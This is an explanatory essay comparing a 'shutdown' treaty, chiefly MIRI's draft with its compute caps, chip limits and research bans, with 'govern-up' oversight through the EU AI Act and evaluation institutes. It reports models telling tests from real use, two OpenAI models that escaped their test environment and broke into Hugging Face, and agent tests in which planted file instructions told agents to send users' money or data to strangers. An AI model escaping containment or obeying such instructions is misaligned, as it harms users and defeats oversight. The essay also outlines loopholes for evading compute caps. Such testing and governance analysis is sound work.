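# Shutdown treaty or managed development: two models for the international governance of frontier AI

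## The two models and the terms needed to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them, and researchers and governments have begun to ask what rules states should agree on. Proposals fall broadly into two groups. Under a shutdown model, states sign a binding agreement that prohibits or caps what developers need to build more advanced AI. Under a govern-up model, states coordinate testing, standards and oversight while development continues. Knowing how a frontier model is built helps show where the two approaches differ, because rules can apply at each step.

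### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections vary in strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

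Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, and the total that goes into a model is its training compute. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the experts' estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' (2025) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At that pace they would need roughly 200 years to reach 10^26. A frontier run therefore takes a very large number of chips, which an inspector can count because they are physical objects. Chips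 differ in speed, so treaty drafters express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

Algorithms, the methods used to train models, are harder to count. As they improve, a given capability takes less training compute, a trend called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. A fixed compute cap, meaning a legal limit on training compute, would therefore allow more capable models every year. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap alone would not pause AI development, even at a level below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of them have the skills to contribute. This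 is why their draft restricts some research as well as chips and training.

Training produces a model's weights. Inference is running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. A treaty can therefore forbid new training while letting existing services continue. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, would leave inference unrestricted for this reason, on the judgement that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that was, the plan would require monitoring inference too. Inspectors would have to detect prohibited workloads, such as the development of biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only approved models, even in small clusters.

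The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. Reasoning systems use extra compute during inference to work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and longer pre-training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and this extra compute. A rule that counts only training FLOP does not capture the gains from running a trained model for longer on each answer.

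### The dangers behind the calls for rules

Misuse is the best documented of the dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

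Loss of control, a more speculative danger, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the experts judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving at autonomous work and more often distinguished tests from real use. Scher and colleagues think this danger outweighs the rest. They expect that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could permanently disempower humanity.

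A contest over AI could also lead to war between states that never lose control of their AI systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win. A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might be quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. They acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures would protect a deterrent even against superintelligence.

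The remaining worry is concentration of power. Scher and colleagues write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it. They concede that a government could abuse parts of their own remedy, which involves tracking chips and researchers.

People also disagree about how likely these outcomes are, but the danger that worries them most already influences which rule they favor. Safeguards on release and use may satisfy someone worried mainly about misuse, while someone who believes that nobody could control a finished superintelligence needs a rule that applies before anyone trains it.

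Those who propose such rules disagree less about whether they should be international. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, collects three arguments that they should be: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation across borders; the harms also cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

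### Two definitions and the origin of the labels

The names "shutdown" and "govern-up" come from a short blog post of 23 December 2025, *Remark on the Concept of AI Governance*, not from an established school of thought. The post contrasts a "supra-national shutdown", with the MIRI draft as the model, with a "supra-national govern-up" framework. Its examples of governing up are the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and a possible accord based on the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's AI safety summit.

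Researchers also classify governance proposals in other ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores four scenarios: national regulation, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allies and companies. Neither the shutdown treaty nor managed development corresponds neatly to these scenarios. An inspection agency, for example, could support either a ban or a system of safety standards.

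Still, the two labels isolate a question that the finer categories obscure, namely whether development at the frontier goes on. Stated exactly:

- The **shutdown model** is a binding international agreement that prohibits or caps the inputs to more advanced AI: large training runs, concentrations of AI chips and certain research.
- The **govern-up model** is international coordination of testing, standards and oversight that manages AI development while it continues.

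"Shutdown" is a slightly misleading name for the first model, since the MIRI draft would keep current AI applications in use. The definition of governing up doesn't require it to be voluntary, and states could bind themselves to common tests as firmly as to a ban.

### Four points of difference

| | Shutdown model | Govern-up model |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules restrict | Inputs: training runs, chips, research | Conduct: how developers test, secure and release models |
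| The default | Forbidden above a limit unless an authority allows it | Allowed unless an authority steps in |
| Timing | Before development | During development and after release |
| Power to order a stop | Part of the design | Varies between proposals |

Even advocates of limits on inputs consider them a second-best choice. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Rules on conduct address the hazard more directly, but they depend on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results from before release do not reliably predict how a system performs, or what risk it poses, in the real world.

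The default matters most when evidence is missing, because a model whose safety is in doubt stays unbuilt under a prohibition but can go ahead under a permission. Scholefield and colleagues describe a version of this dispute among writers on AI testing. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries must.

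The distinction between training and inference affects when a rule can apply. A rule that applies before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built. Later action may come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights for download. But acting early also means giving up whatever good the model would have done, and deciding on weaker evidence than would be available later.

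Some proposals for managed development include the power to order a stop, so the blog post overstates the contrast when it presents governing up as a steering committee "lacking ultimate authority to stop development". That description fits information-sharing between AI safety institutes reasonably well, but Scholefield and colleagues also recommend a treaty under which states pause a model's development if their AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable. Both governance models can therefore include the power to halt development, but they differ in whether a halt is the starting position or the exception.

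### What "supranational" means

The blogger applied "supra-national" to any mechanism above the level of individual states. Political scientists use the word more strictly. The University of Portsmouth's teaching text *Sovereignty, Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism* (2013) distinguishes intergovernmental from supranational arrangements by whether states keep a veto. In an intergovernmental arrangement, each state can normally block a decision it dislikes. A supranational body can bind a state that disagrees, because its members have given up the veto, though they consented by joining and can in principle leave. The text treats the two as ends of a continuum and notes that no EU institution sits perfectly at either end.

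The European Union is the standard example, and its AI law shows what the word means in practice. Since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has had the power to request access to the most advanced models for evaluation, require measures against risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. The Commission imposes these fines directly, without going through national regulators (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), and no single member government has to approve them. But the power to withdraw a model covers only its sale and availability in Europe, so the Commission can't use it to halt a training run in California or Hangzhou.

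Most proposals under both labels stop well short of this and are intergovernmental. The MIRI draft is the supposed model of a supranational shutdown, but its executive council begins with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. Each can also veto the technical body beneath the council. The arrangement is plainly intergovernmental for those two powers, but it looks different for every other party, since a country without a seat would have to accept council decisions it could not veto. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the states that sign their treaty.

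ICT4Peace (2026) proposes combining a narrow set of binding rules for extreme risks with voluntary technical cooperation around them and full national discretion over everything else. It draws an analogy with banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. As Finke notes, international agreements constrain how states exercise their sovereignty but are not generally understood to replace it. A government could therefore join a shutdown treaty or a govern-up framework of this kind without accepting a European-style higher authority.

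### A hard case: the licence to train

A treaty that allows training above a certain amount of compute only with a licence resembles a shutdown on all four points of comparison: it applies to an input, forbids by default, takes effect before training and lets an authority refuse. It still meets the definition of governing up if the authority grants licences to developers who pass their audits, because frontier development then continues under supervision.

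A treaty can be classified by what its licences permit. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend requires a developer above the threshold to submit to audits of its models, security and management, with tests at intervals during development. It sets no ceiling on capability, so a developer that keeps passing may build more capable models than any that exist. This makes it a govern-up treaty, though one with strong means of slowing or stopping development.

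The MIRI draft also contains a licensing system. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal except for specific activities that the coalition's officials deem safe. The largest runs of 2025 were probably at least a hundred times bigger than that ceiling, so developers can get ordinary approval only for models trained with a small fraction of frontier compute. The draft is therefore still a shutdown treaty, although it allows supervised training below the ceiling.

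Some proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues combine several tiers of restrictions. Tolga Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, including by the laboratory. That upper limit is also below the largest training runs of 2025, so the treaty fits the shutdown model for as long as the limit stays there.

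A licensing rule with no ceiling can still amount to a ban if nobody can meet its conditions. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that developers cannot do this in practice. A treaty that required such proof for a licence would therefore prevent frontier training without formally prohibiting it. If scientific advances later made the proof possible, developers could begin to qualify for licences. The requirement would then work as what Finke calls a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits in an agreement once it is met.

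## What a shutdown treaty would prohibit

The MIRI draft is among the most detailed shutdown treaties. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. Its first article bans artificial superintelligence, but that ban would be hard to apply on its own. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector can tell whether a half-trained model will become one. Later articles therefore ban the steps that lead there: large training runs, concentrations of chips outside supervised sites, and certain research. A developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to have been trying to build a superintelligence, so an inspector has to establish only how large the run was.

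### Limits on training

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must first give the treaty's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese, must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which stops developers from using a permitted run to try out a new method. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and can pause the run if the copies show worrying capabilities.

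The technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would oversee the exempted runs.

The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate it. Without this rule, a developer could take a powerful existing model and continue training it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them, but think one could stop large modifications.

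The draft's counting rules close some loopholes. They define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best settings. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so the rules count either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher, to stop developers from lowering the total by switching formats.

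Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They set the cap at 10^24 because they expect models at that level to be harmless with current algorithms, and even if those algorithms improve somewhat. They err on the low side because a cap that is too low would deprive the world of useful models, while they think one that is too high could end in human extinction. They want a number because it leaves less to argue about than a description does. Their precedent is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

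### How the cap compares with existing models

Several well-known models exceed the cap, some by a wide margin. The estimates below come from Scher and colleagues, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
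| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | More than 10^25 | More than 10 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held for another year, a frontier run in 2026 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,500 times the cap.

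The draft would push new training back below the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and below that of models anyone can already download. A new model trained at the cap would still be better than an old one of the same size, because methods have improved. But the treaty would forbid developers from repeating training runs that produced models people already use without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues compare this rollback with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the size of existing fleets and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

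### Chips outside supervised sites

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a facility that their government has declared to the technical body. Two standard servers with eight H100s each may stay in an ordinary office, but a third in the same building would break the limit. Chips in different places count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task. The draft also limits an undeclared cluster's combined memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread one training run over many small sites.

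These limits would change nothing for most people. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

Each government has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every larger cluster in its territory, move it into a declared facility and register the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.

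Owners would keep their data centres and chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks. Moving the chips from smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may need to build more space first, so the 120-day deadline looks ambitious. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, and only the MIRI draft requires this consolidation.

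Factories would have to stop making AI chips unless inspectors could track the output. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

A harsher treaty could require countries to destroy existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break out would first have to rebuild an entire industry, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. They decided against this option because it would also end the safe uses of AI that they want to preserve.

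### What 16 chips could train

The chip limit and the training cap are meant to work together, and simple arithmetic shows how well they do. The time a training run takes is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed which training achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them manage:

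16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate they need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

| Limit in the draft | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
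| 10^22 FLOP: approval required | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The chip limit works fairly well for enforcing the main cap. Someone with a legal, undeclared cluster would have to run it for years to train one prohibited model, and by then the model would probably be out of date. The limit is much less useful for enforcing the approval rule, since a lab could pass 10^22 FLOP within weeks in an uninspected building. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

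The limit on additional training of older models is more vulnerable. The owner of 16 chips could download a powerful model and exceed that limit in ten weeks to six months. Scher and colleagues give times only for the lowest and highest limits and don't discuss this case, although it may matter more than the other two because the downloaded model could already be far above the cap.

Developers could also get around the limit by pooling clusters. Ten groups with 16 chips each, worth about $5 million in total at 2025 prices, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks on the faster assumptions if they could share the work without losing speed. The draft forbids such pooling, however far apart the clusters are. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites, since better methods would make cheating easier.

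A lower limit would narrow these gaps. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility, but that would only double the times in the table, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they include them in their proposed treaty because better algorithms could undo a limit on compute alone.

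Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as they assume, developers could match Grok 4 within the cap in just under six years. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of the annual reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the fastest rate, matching Grok 4 would take about 18 months.

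These calculations assume that research would continue at its old pace after large training runs had stopped. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests that assumption. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute and hardware each had taken to develop. Half could still have been developed with no more than eight H100s, which is half the number the draft leaves unmonitored. The result was the same with total compute capped at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

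Half of the inventions may not amount to half of the progress, because a few ideas matter much more than the rest. Barnett also finds that, among innovations that did need significant resources, the requirement has doubled every year, so a cap might hold back future research more than it would have held back past research. Still, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the finding. It argues that some advances work even at low compute, and that developers could use them to improve models without crossing a threshold. It also mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The large models of 2025 would still be running under the MIRI draft, so developers could distill them if the list of approved techniques allowed it.

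Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have time to see gradual improvements weakening the treaty, but they might have very little warning of an invention of that size. A wholly different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, in which case the hardware rules would not cover it.

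The draft therefore restricts work on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- methods for training across scattered sites or for evading the compute limits;
- the manufacture of AI chips and their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, which would use less electricity and so be easier to hide.

A division of the technical body would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. The treaty would also prohibit funding, teaching or publishing the banned research.

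The line between banned and permitted research would be difficult to draw. Suppose a team working on medical scans discovers a cheaper way to train any neural network. The discovery may be illegal even though the project is legal. The draft calls for each government to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would also raise a constitutional question that nuclear secrecy law has left open. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled it. A ban on publishing AI research would affect a much larger field. Barnett's figures are good evidence that a lasting halt needs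 limits on research, but they can't show that governments would manage to impose them.

### What would stay legal

Companies could keep running existing chatbots, but only in supervised data centres. If inspectors could not establish what a site's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch them off. Researchers could keep working on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Small training runs would need no permission.

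How freely existing models could be run under a treaty depends on how capable they are. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially by themselves. If a later model could, they would want controls on its inference too. A treaty adopted later could therefore leave less freedom to run the models that exist by then.

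A company might also improve an existing model without retraining it, by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. The draft's list of restricted research names training methods, which seems to leave such improvements unrestricted. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to include advances in inference algorithms. Since developers now get much of their progress this way, how complete the halt was would depend on how the technical body interpreted the article on restricted research.

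### Other versions of the prohibition

Other proposals share the aim but would forbid different things. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a cap at the same level two years before MIRI did. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, resembles the MIRI draft in most of its articles. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work mainly through the hardware.

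| Proposal | Cap on training | Chips | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Above 16 H100-equivalents, only in declared sites | Restricted if it advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10^24 FLOP | Same limit, without the memory rule | Restricted more broadly |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | States report large concentrations | No restriction |
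| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Adjustable; 10^25 FLOP given as an example | Tracking, production limits and built-in controls | No restriction |

Unlike the MIRI draft, Miotti's treaty leaves research alone and sets no limit on the size of a chip cluster. It is stricter in one respect, because it prohibits the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development, with no exception for existing models. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already in public use. The treaty's own summary mentions only development, so Miotti may not have intended this. Systems above 10^21 FLOP would face safety regulation, whereas MIRI's approval rule begins at ten times that threshold. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that cites Miotti's treaty, proposes starting with national caps in the United States and the United Kingdom and then seeking a global moratorium.

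The two caps also differ in the capability they allow, even though both are 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 would have needed about nine times as much compute in late 2023. Miotti expected the required compute to fall and provided for a review of the threshold at least once a year.

The book's treaty is stricter on research than the MIRI draft. It would restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and anything that makes frontier AI more efficient to develop or use, which could include work that only makes an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The MIRI draft restricts such work only if it would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification. The MIRI draft is stricter on medium-sized training runs, which always need written approval from both inspectors. Under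 the book's treaty, a run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. According to a footnote in the book's treaty, the treaty's 16-chip limit is twice what the book describes as clearly safe.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to make prohibited training physically difficult. Manufacturers would build limits into chips, so that a large cluster could shut down once it passed an agreed amount of compute, or chips would stop working unless their owner held a valid licence. Registers would track chips from the factory to the user, and export controls and production quotas would limit how many reached the market. This would make governments less dependent on catching violators afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that much of this technology isn't ready. Chips already in use also don't have it. Their plan wouldn't restrict research,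 so the kind of progress that Barnett measured could undermine it.

Other proposals set the cap much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list two at 10^27 FLOP, including one from 2025 that Miotti co-wrote. A cap at that level would permit a run the size of Grok 4 but stop training runs from growing much further. The MIRI draft, which also counts as a shutdown treaty, sets a cap a thousand times lower and would cut runs to a small fraction of their present size.

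The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. It does not specify a compute cap, a chip limit or an inspectorate. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one example of how such a ban could work in practice, but a person could sign the statement and still reject their limits on research or prefer a cap a thousand times higher.

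## What a govern-up framework would require

Nobody has drafted a govern-up framework in as much detail as the MIRI treaty. The parts of such a framework are scattered across a European law, a network of testing institutes, company promises and a few academic designs. To see how they might fit together, suppose an American company plans to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it around the world, including in Europe.

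### The path of one model

No worldwide agreement requires the company to take any of the following steps. EU law requires some of them, and the rest depend on national rules or the company's goodwill.

The company would assess the risk before training starts. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that it file a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. The company would set out what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will protect the weights from theft and which tests it plans to run. A regulator might at first only comment on the document, and later gain the power to refuse a run. The EU's AI Act already makes part of this compulsory. Scholefield and colleagues note that it classes general-purpose models trained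 with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk.

Next, outsiders test the model, ideally during training as well as at the end. They might check whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. The testers could work for a government institute or an independent organisation, and they need close access to the model, sometimes including its weights. The European Commission can demand such access. The United States relies more on consent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for these tests in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

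Some companies have gone further and offered to let outside evaluators work inside the firm. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes the idea on the condition that evaluators control what they publish, no AI company owns them, and no payment depends on what they find. It also asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. These are requests, however, and a company that dislikes one evaluator can still invite another.

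The testers then compare their results with a shared standard, which is the framework's largest gap. A standard has to specify how to run a test, so that scores from Singapore and London are comparable, and how high a score is too dangerous. The government institutes published their first joint guidance on method in July 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, and elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. These topics don't include the score at which a developer should stop.

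At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they would identify thresholds of severe risk, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France. In practice, companies write their own thresholds. An institute can therefore find that a model is unusually good at cyberattacks but have no internationally agreed limit to compare it with.

If the results look bad, someone has to decide whether to release the model. Belfield describes a release gate, where a regulator approves the model or sends it back for more tests, stronger safeguards or further post-training. Under European law, a developer can release a model without prior approval, and the Commission has to step in if it objects. In countries without comparable powers, the company decides.

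After release, the company monitors the model and reports problems. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission now takes complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a model, and it has a separate channel for whistleblowers. This should make it less dependent on what developers choose to disclose.

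Finally, the people who wrote the standard revise it. Algorithmic progress makes compute thresholds outdated especially fast, and the AI Act leaves the AI Office to adjust the European one. The institutes next plan to write guidance on agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Each government can decide whether to follow that guidance.

### The institutes and their joint tests

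The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

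The network's new name no longer includes the word "safety", and its members now describe their work as strengthening the science of evaluation. They have no authority over developers or over one another. The American institute, part of NIST, intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement (NIST, 2026).

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows roughly how far the members had come by early 2026. They agreed on eight principles, including that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that others should be able to repeat it. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm. A regulator who wanted to stop a release because of a test result would need an answer to that question.

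The network's most substantial product is its joint tests. An earlier exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, which tested agents. The list of participants includes every member except the United States. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led a part on hacking.

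For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Human reviewers passed the larger model's behaviour on about 46% of tasks, averaged across languages, and the smaller model's on about 23%.

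Those numbers overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, on some tasks, by mishandling a tool. The institutes also had two other models grade the same work to see whether software could replace the human reviewers. Their grades differed from the humans' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the model, usually because the models were too lenient. In one case they found no problem with a request to move money out of stolen accounts.

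Seah and colleagues stress that they were more interested in improving the methods than in the scores, and they identify the tested models only by letter. The exercise gave nine governments some shared experience of testing agents, which few had before, but it imposed no obligations on developers.

### Promises, reports and the United Nations

The companies made their best-known promises at a series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in South Korea, France and India. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on which capabilities they would treat as dangerous and what they would do if their models reached them. Belfield notes that the published policies describe "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, with stricter requirements at higher levels. By early 2025, according to Scholefield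 and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were reporting tests for some dangerous capabilities.

These commitments have had an effect, but no one can enforce them. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its policy and, with more difficulty, whether the company follows it. When Belfield wrote in 2024, the summits had no permanent secretariat to do even this checking. Each host government supplied its own staff, so a new team took over at the next summit.

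The International AI Safety Report grew out of the same summits. An interim version appeared at Seoul, and two full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Written by experts, it summarises the evidence and leaves policy to governments. It has no formal power, but it is useful to a govern-up framework because officials who disagree about rules can at least argue from the same description of the risks.

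In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two more bodies, backed by a much wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, whose main task is to write an annual report that summarises research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the subject, with that report before them. China and the many developing countries outside the institutes' network can take part.

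Neither UN body can examine a model or bind a state. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also doubt that the UN can keep up with the technology. UN members usually decide by consensus, so the most reluctant government has a lot of influence over the text.

### The European rules

Of these institutions, only the EU's can give orders to developers. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines took effect a year later. The Commission can evaluate a model before its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). 高 notes that the AI Office can also demand documents and information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever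 is higher.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how a developer can meet these duties. Chatham House correctly describes the code as contested and non-binding, although most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. But a company that rejects the code still has to obey the Act and must show in another way that it does.

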